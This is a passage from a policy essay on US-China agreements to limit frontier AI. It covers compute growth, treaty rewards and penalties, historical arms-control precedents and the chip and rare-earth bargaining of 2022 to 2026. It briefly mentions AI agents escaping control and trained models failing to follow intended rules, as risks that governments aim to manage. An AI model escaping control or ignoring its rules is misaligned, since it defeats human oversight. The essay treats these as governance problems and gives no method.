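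The figure for 2040 is very rough. Plan A gives a range for how fast compute grows after 2033, and Davidson uses the middle of it. The ends of the range imply explosions about 240 and 1,600 times faster.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raised the more basic objection that some work takes time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it in a day. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day, but a weaker reason to doubt a 25-fold speed-up, which would fit that year into about two weeks. Even two weeks would leave a rival very little time to respond.

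*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger. Researchers would know more about alignment in 2040 than in 2030, which could make even a faster intelligence explosion safer. Davidson accepts that the harm in his scenario depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. If an explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would make little difference. If a compute shortage would otherwise have prevented one, Plan A could create a new danger.

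He also worries about published but forbidden algorithms, which a cheating state could adopt almost at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another might start one first, and therefore reason to act before the others.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the rivals would have to spend years building before they could race at full speed. Its main secrecy problem is that software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does. He suggests better security, along with algorithms that work well only on very large systems or on the hardware of approved projects.

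He would limit hardware first because that keeps more options open. Governments could build more later if they found they needed it for safety, but if they let compute grow first, they would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course.

Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres. His main reply was that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Barnett's ranking supports him, since it lists algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of hardware as only difficult. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that software is less predictable and harder to govern, because someone might find a new design that learns from far less data.

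Growth in compute and progress in algorithms are both hard to undo. Governments could destroy data centres but might be unwilling to, and they might be unable to erase an algorithm even if they badly wanted to. Plan A proposes MACD, which is meant to remove the new compute if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if governments would really use MACD, and Davidson's is stronger if they would hesitate.

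The MIRI draft avoids this choice by restricting both training and research, which would mean giving up many of the benefits of progress in either.

### How limits divide power

The dispute over software and hardware is also a dispute about China. Under Plan A, China would gain compute and could read American algorithms. Forethought's essay gives the plan's projected shares of the world's compute:

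| | Before the deal | In 2040 under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| All other countries | 12% | 45% |

The United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China to having less than twice as much. But if the world's total grew 10,000-fold, American compute would still grow more than 4,000-fold, while Chinese compute would grow 25,000-fold. An American government that cared only about prosperity could be delighted with this, but one that cared about its position relative to China might not be.

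The starting figures may exaggerate China's gain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11%, based on Epoch AI data, and assumes it will reach about 15% by 2031 in its default scenario. The forecast measures compute by electricity use, which overstates China's share because Huawei's chips need more power for the same work. Even so, China might gain only a few percentage points over what it would have had without a deal. Other countries would gain the most, with their combined share almost quadrupling.

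Each country would also store as much compute as it had before the deal, beyond its rival's reach. If the two powers destroyed everything they had built since the deal, the United States would regain its tenfold advantage in hardware. But China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips. Davidson fears that China's stronger industry could then help it win a renewed race, and he would like versions of the plan that better preserve the present balance.

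The proposal to freeze hardware at pre-deal shares would leave China with a tenth of American compute for as long as the agreement lasted. That makes the proposal attractive to Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to sign unless it strongly feared a race or got something else in return.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a fixed ratio can become a grievance. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

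Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. The deal was better for Japan than a naval race, which it couldn't afford against a country that could build so many more ships. That was partly why Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted the ratio.

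Many Japanese officers, however, compared the ratio with equality rather than with an arms race that Japan would lose, and regarded it as a mark of inferiority. The powers also shifted their competition to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the other two leading navies, failed to get it, and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

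Plan A's projected shares would give China about 57% as much compute as the United States in 2040, close to the naval ratio Japan accepted in 1922 and rejected 12 years later. China might find this ratio easier to accept because it would be rising from a much lower one. But a China used to catching up could object if the rise stopped there, and an American government that expected the rise to continue could prefer to leave the deal while still well ahead.

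## Rewards and penalties that could hold an agreement together

A government that could gain by leaving an agreement will stay only if its rivals use promises and threats to make staying worth more. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, explained when each is likely to work.

### What makes a promise or a threat work

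A state doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to deliver a promised reward once the other side complies. If everyone kept a limit for decades, states would spend almost nothing on penalties and a great deal on rewards, which might seem a reason to rely on threats alone.

But the target has to believe the threat. Few governments would believe that a rival would risk nuclear war over an undeclared cluster of 100 chips, though they might well believe it would stop selling them chips. A proportionate penalty can therefore work better than an extreme one. The target also needs assurance that the pressure will end if it complies, since a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in.

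President Kennedy used both penalties and rewards in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He answered the Soviet missiles with a naval blockade, kept an air strike in reserve, and promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed the missiles. He also promised privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles.

Assurances are easy to break. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and other countries lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. China would have reason to remember this if the United States offered it rewards for limiting AI development.

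Schelling proposed dividing a large exchange into small ones. Two donors who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does may both fear paying first. Paying in small instalments limits what each risks at a time. Two governments could trade each month's chip deliveries for a month of inspections. Like any gradual trade in compute, this fails if a single step can give one side a decisive advantage.

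### The rewards on offer

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three ways to share the benefits of AI: through resources, access or profits. Other proposals add joint research, relief from export controls and security assurances.

| Reward | Who pays | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | The exporting country, in lost advantage, though its chip companies gain sales | It can stop future deliveries, but not recover chips already delivered |
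| Supervised compute | The countries and companies that own the data centres | Yes, at once, if the data centres are on its own soil |
| Shared research | The country with more secrets | No |
| A share of economic gains | AI companies or taxpayers in the richer country | It can stop future payments |
| Relief from export controls | The country that gives up the controls as leverage | It can restore the controls, but not recover what it has sold |
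| Security assurances | The stronger country, in freedom of action | Yes, unless something besides its word binds it |

A reward that the giver can withdraw gives the receiver a lasting reason to comply, but leaves the receiver dependent on the giver's goodwill. Chips are a compromise between a permanent reward and one that can be withdrawn at any time. Scher and colleagues note that chips usually last only a few years, so an importer must keep qualifying for new ones. Chipmaking machines are riskier to sell, because a country could join an agreement, use the machines to build up its own chip industry and then leave.

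The supplier could also keep some control over chips after delivery. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to AI chips that could prove how their owner had used them and block forbidden uses. The chips could require an operating licence, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips. A buyer that suspected this would value the chips less.

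The main reward in the MIRI draft is access to supervised compute. Only members may own and use large clusters of AI chips, and they must accept monitoring. This would attract countries that have few chips, but it offers little to the United States and China, which already have large clusters and would have to accept new restrictions on them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international AI laboratory that would share its advances with every member, since sharing them with one more country takes almost no extra effort. But nobody can take that knowledge back from a member that later cheats.

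Alignment research is easier to share than capabilities research because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The paper compares such research to the information the United States shared during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But alignment research is poor leverage, because a government that would suffer from its rival's accident can't credibly threaten to withhold the means of preventing it.

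A share of the economic gains from AI is likely to matter most to countries far from the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that benefit-sharing could also increase leading countries' global market share, so they might recover some of the cost.

Security assurances cost little money, but they are hard to believe. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

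*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether a state with powerful AI could bind itself more firmly, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. But current training methods sometimes fail to make models behave as intended, and rivals would need a way to check that the rules were in place. The ability to make such commitments also has a disadvantage, because adversaries could pressure the United States into making them.

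### Technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leading state could persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing some of its technology. They took the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of a weapons programme.

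In one model of such a bargain, two states build up AI knowledge over many rounds. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has ordinary benefits, but one discovery will also produce "transformative AI" and give its discoverer a lasting advantage. Nobody knows which discovery that will be. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to acting without a deal, which usually means racing.

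The leader could pay the laggard instead of sharing technology. A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and resume racing. Regular payments can fail because the laggard does no research while it is being paid, and eventually falls too far behind to threaten a race. The leader then stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. This advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off. In some other cases, only payments work.

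A deal can also depend on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one example, both states accept the bargain only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race only a quarter as bad, no gap produces a deal, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. High stakes can therefore make cooperation easier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which assumes an American lead of about seven months, also warns that states' incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap.

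The bargain can survive poor monitoring. Even if the leader can't see what the laggard is researching, the laggard may decide that secret research is not worthwhile when transformative AI is far away or accidents are very harmful. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them. But the laggard then can't tell an honest leader that has found nothing new from one that is withholding discoveries, and the deal may collapse.

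The bargain is seriously flawed as a model for the United States and China because it ends the race but the leader still goes on to build transformative AI first. China would be agreeing to the outcome it has most reason to fear. The model also leaves out the possibility that the laggard could sabotage or attack the leader.

In the model, sharing is worthwhile for the United States because it wins the prize. If both countries accepted a limit, the United States would no longer win that prize and would need another reason to share, such as fear of losing control. It would also have to offer China more than China already gets through distillation and espionage.

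### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main real-world example of such a trade. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to other countries. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including some that were close to being able to build them, objected that they would be giving up that option and getting nothing in return. The superpowers revised the text, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

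Historians disagree about how much this promise mattered. Stafford and Trager discuss the objection that the United States wasn't committed to helping countries that signed and was willing to help some that didn't. They answer that the treaty would have been very hard to sell without the promise. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have, although American and Soviet protection of allies also helps explain this.

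Some of the shared technology did contribute to weapons. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. Most major suppliers then began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and the prospect of civilian help persuaded some countries to join.

Stafford and Trager cite several studies suggesting that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. One of these studies also finds that countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither result proves cause and effect, because a government that already wants weapons has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and a government that doesn't want them gives up little by signing.

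AI would be harder to share safely than nuclear power. Inspectors can count a reactor's fuel, and a country must take further visible steps to turn that fuel into a bomb. A model that does office work may also be able to do AI research, and anyone with the weights can copy them. The leader could let the laggard use its models online without explaining how they work. But this would resemble a regular payment, since the laggard would learn less and less about how to race.

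The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, with only a vague duty to disarm eventually. It is therefore a better guide to what the United States and China could jointly offer other countries than to what they could offer each other.

### Penalties, from protest to force

The measures in the MIRI draft can be arranged from mild to severe:

1. **Protest.** A state that suspects a violation notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
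2. **Closer control.** The treaty's council can demand more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware.
3. **Economic pressure.** Members can restrict trade, for example with tariffs, and impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. **Denial of chips.** Members need permission to transfer AI chips or chipmaking machines, so the treaty's authorities can cut off a violator's supply.
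5. **Force.** As a last resort, members can sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips or carry out military strikes on AI hardware.

Under the draft, a state that uses force must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. It can't use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the danger has passed. These rules provide the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs. The draft also requires members not to retaliate against justified attacks, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep that promise.

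The penalties also have to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains G from a successful breakout and loses P if others catch it in time, which happens with probability q. The state can expect to lose by cheating if qP > (1 − q)G. If the chance of getting caught is one in two, the penalty must be larger than the gain, and if it is one in five, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. Tariffs might deter a state from seeking a small commercial advantage, but no tariff could outweigh lasting dominance. To prevent a bid for dominance, other states would have to catch the project early and stop it by denying it chips or using force.

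The nuclear cases that Scher and colleagues cite fit this reasoning. Sanctions hurt North Korea, but it kept building nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges in 2010. The two countries also bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Like Iraq in 1981, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

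China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* cites the security scholar William Norris, who argues that states influence each other's economies by changing companies' incentives. Economic sanctions could therefore make a private AI company give up a project, but they might barely affect a secret government laboratory.

The draft's enforcement is weakest against its two most important members. Because the council acts by consensus, either member could block a decision to punish itself. Each could still act alone against the other on credible evidence, but whether it did would depend on how much it was willing to risk. Weak enforcement is common. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that many international bodies have no direct power to enforce their rules.

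A state would also face heavy penalties for leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After that, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for terms this strict, which would discourage cautious governments from joining as well as members from leaving.

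### States that stay outside

Every country that stayed out would make the agreement harder to keep. In a LessWrong post, MIRI warns that researchers could move to such countries, members could secretly run projects there, and companies there could undercut competitors that had to pay for monitoring. Members would also have to spend money watching countries that had no interest in superintelligence.

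MIRI's proposal starts with incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with money and expertise. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would refuse to import AI services from those countries and could restrict the supply of raw materials to them. If an outside country tried to build superintelligence anyway, it would face the same escalating penalties as a member, from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

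The research ban would also apply to people who moved abroad, and researchers who left to continue the banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for an outside country to hire.

The coalition would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

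If the United States, China and their close allies all joined the agreement, other countries would struggle to make advanced chips, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. The plan would work less well if better algorithms made large clusters unnecessary, though MIRI thinks a country short of compute would need many years to develop such algorithms.

The AI agreement treats outsiders much more harshly than the nuclear treaty does. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear treaty, and no coalition attacked them when they built nuclear weapons. Countries that had no part in writing the AI agreement might reasonably resent being threatened with force for breaking it.

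Governments might also doubt that they would receive the promised rewards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule offered chip exports to undecided countries if they adopted American standards and protections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The next administration announced the rule's repeal before companies had to comply with it (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

### Would Washington refuse whatever Beijing wants?

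Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's concessions to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would attract Beijing but are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable to Washington. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment. He says both countries might fear AI and still be unable to agree on how power should be divided.

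The objection is strongest if the two governments care only about their relative power, because every gain for one is then a loss for the other. If both also fear a catastrophe, there are more deals that both would accept, though they still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

Recent chip sales are an imperfect test of chip access as a reward. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let American companies sell high-end chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) cites reports that Beijing would limit the purchases. According to the Fudan University scholars, Trump said after the May 2026 summit that China had chosen not to approve Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own.

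Washington therefore made a concession that Friedman's argument might suggest it would refuse, and got no limit on AI in return. Beijing didn't seem to want the concession very much, but the chips involved weren't America's best, and China may have been trying to look less dependent than it was.

China's response does support another of Friedman's points, that its leaders may prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one that depends on foreigners. Congressional testimony published by Brookings (2026) also describes a Chinese effort to develop everything from chips to applications. If China wants independence more than chips, an American promise not to obstruct its chip industry might attract it more than a promise to supply chips. Not obstructing the industry would be a larger concession, because Washington couldn't later cut off chips that China made for itself.

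Friedman also doubts that either government could make credible promises. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and private companies, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China can direct its industry more easily, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work.

A deal between the two he describes may be possible. Stafford and Trager show how a leader could share technology to help a laggard advance while keeping its own lead constant. The United States might accept this more readily than equality, though China would have to accept second place for as long as the deal lasted.

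Friedman would begin with small, reversible steps. The two countries could notify each other of certain activities, open some civilian data centres to inspection, agree on tests for dangerous abilities, and conditionally ease export controls. This resembles Schelling's method of instalments, and neither side would lose much if the other cheated. But small rewards will probably secure only small restraints, and if AI research is fully automated within a few years, there may not be time for enough of these steps.

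### Linking AI to trade or Taiwan

If the two governments can't agree on AI alone, one could offer the other a concession in another area, as the United States and Britain did for Japan in 1922 when they promised not to build new fortifications in parts of the Pacific.

The earlier invented numbers illustrate how this could work. When both states were overconfident and neither saw much danger, state A wanted at least 0.71 of the prize and state B at least 0.54, so no division satisfied both. Suppose A is the United States and B is China, and the United States gives up 0.03 to offer tariff relief worth 0.30 to China. If the United States then gets 0.74 of the AI prize and China gets 0.26, the United States ends up with 0.71 in total and China with 0.56, so both accept.

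For this to work, the tariff relief must be worth more to China than it costs the United States, and the difference must be about a quarter of the value of the whole AI prize. That is conceivable if the two countries are competing over an ordinary industry, but if they think the winner will dominate the world, no tariff cut could be worth so much. Side payments are therefore most useful for closing a small gap, or for limits that require little sacrifice from each country.

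Linking AI limits to trade would also make them vulnerable to every trade dispute. If China suspended inspections whenever the United States raised a tariff, the United States couldn't tell whether China was bargaining or starting to race past the limits. Each government would also have a reason to start dangerous projects so that the other would offer concessions to stop them.

Unconditional concessions may bring nothing in return. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that Trump blocked a stopover by Taiwan's president, halted arms sales to the island and let Nvidia sell AI chips to China. Beijing still put six more American companies on its sanctions lists, three of them for doing business with Taiwan's military. This is weak evidence about what a conditional offer would achieve, since Trump had not made these concessions part of a deal on AI.

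Trading away Taiwan would be especially dangerous. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, so control of the island could give China much of the compute that the agreement was supposed to limit. Taiwan's government would resist any bargain at its expense, and Japan and South Korea might doubt American promises to protect them. China could also abandon a limit on AI after gaining Taiwan, and the United States would have no comparable way to take back its concession.

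## How chips, minerals and talks have been traded so far

The United States cut China off from the best AI chips in 2022 without naming terms on which it would resume sales. The two governments began trading chip controls for other concessions only in 2025, after China had shown that it could withhold minerals that American factories needed.

### Controls without a price, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China AI chips above set levels of computing power and data-transfer speed, and it expected to refuse applications. The rules also covered the machines that make such chips and stopped Americans from helping China's advanced chip factories. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The only concession by China that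 would have satisfied that aim was agreeing to stay behind.

China lost legal access to Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips, and American companies lost sales in a very large market. China Focus notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than in the United States. It also notes that the industry's trade association warned the export controls could harm American chipmaking without improving national security.

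Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. The A800 and H800 exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly than the originals but were otherwise similar. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department banned both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them.

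China retaliated in small steps. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory maker. That August it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 more companies. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chinese exporters lost customers, and Washington did not loosen any controls in return.

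### Rare earths put chips on the table

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into heat-resistant magnets in cars, missiles and industrial robots. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus, and an even larger share of refining.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. By May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of magnets. China's magnet makers lost sales as a result. They also lost some of their future market, because the US government took a stake in an American rare-earth mine and guaranteed it a minimum price.

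The United States had meanwhile banned sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. In May the two governments cut their tariffs. But American officials complained that China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States restricted exports of chip-design software. After talks in London in June, China issued the licences faster and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets.

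Allowing H20 sales was the first time since 2022 that Washington had loosened its controls on AI chips for China, and Lutnick said it did so in exchange for magnets. There is some reason to doubt him, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales and the government later took 15% of the revenue. The administration may have wanted the sales anyway and used the magnets to justify them. Beijing also showed little enthusiasm for the H20. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed backdoors in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

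### The Busan truce

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It said it would review case by case any applications to use the metals in advanced chips or in AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

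Trump and Xi settled the dispute on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended the October controls for a year, promised to act against exports of fentanyl ingredients, and agreed to buy American soybeans.

The two governments described the rare-earth terms differently. The White House said China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences that amounted to removing the April controls too. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced only that it would suspend the October controls. China therefore kept the licensing system that had closed the Ford factory, and could tighten it again.

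On technology, both governments mostly gave up restrictions that were only weeks old. The American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place, as did the system China introduced in April. A government that can trade new restrictions for concessions has a reason to create more of them before each negotiation. While the dispute lasted, it still harmed companies in both countries, which could not know whether the next month's supplies would arrive.

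### Chips in 2026

The American offer became more generous in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Chinese companies have ordered few. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could license and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own.

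Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the first two meetings, they set up a Board of Trade, planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two sides still argued about their earlier deal. On a 6 November call, American officials pressed China on its previous pledges and said they would assess how the Busan terms were being carried out (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes*).

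Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the export rules did not clearly prevent. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion.

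The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The bureau normally writes the export rules itself, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such an arrangement before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

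Since the Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, it is well placed to trade looser controls for concessions on AI, but it made no such offer publicly in Shenzhen. The rule included no demands on Beijing, and Trump did not announce that he would soften it in exchange for anything. Xi still met him, which suggests that China will tolerate this much tightening to preserve the truce.

### Talks on AI itself

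The American and Chinese delegations came to their May 2024 meeting in Geneva expecting different conversations. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and there was no second round. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in a statement that China Focus calls brief and non-binding. AI barely came up in Busan a year later. The Chinese account listed it as one of several areas where the countries might cooperate, and Trump said he had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's best line of chips at the time.

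The talks that led to the present arrangement took place within trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their teams' exchanges about AI during trade consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent said afterwards he wanted to start discussing protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. He also said that American AI companies were responsible for their own products and could slow down their research whenever they liked, which implies that a slowdown is not something to negotiate with China.

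The Washington summit later that week produced the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and its Chinese counterpart, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts agree in substance but differ in some of their wording. The table takes its quotations of both from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
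|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meaning AI in general | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

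The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Although the disagreement is harmless in itself, it shows that the two governments can leave the same summit with different accounts of what they agreed. A numerical limit on training would leave much less room for such differences.

The incident channel has no public definition of an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found none in the White House text, and Berkowitz could not tell what either side would have to report. Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without those details,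 a government that kept quiet about an accident could claim it wasn't serious enough to report.

China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported talking to China but said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

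### Did the November exchange happen?

The two governments' agendas for November overlapped. Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, went further on incidents. It called for the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk, then on which events they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. It cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations who said time had been too short in September and the specifics would have to wait for November.

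It is unclear whether the dialogue met. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or any result from one. Bessent didn't describe a session in his interview the next day. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still listed the next dialogue for November. If officials met separately, neither government publicized a result.

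The only result Bessent claimed was that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Later in the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The narrower version would still extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but it might let an officer approve a campaign and leave AI to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement.

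BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent described such an agreement.

The two governments have therefore negotiated communication and some loose principles about weapons, but no limit on AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

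These talks could still help prepare for a deal on limits, because governments won't agree on a limit meant to prevent a serious loss of control until they agree on what one looks like. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts told CBS News that the September summit produced no major breakthrough but mattered because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. But the same officials handle AI and trade, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue will probably be one of the easier things for either government to suspend.

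### What the controls achieved

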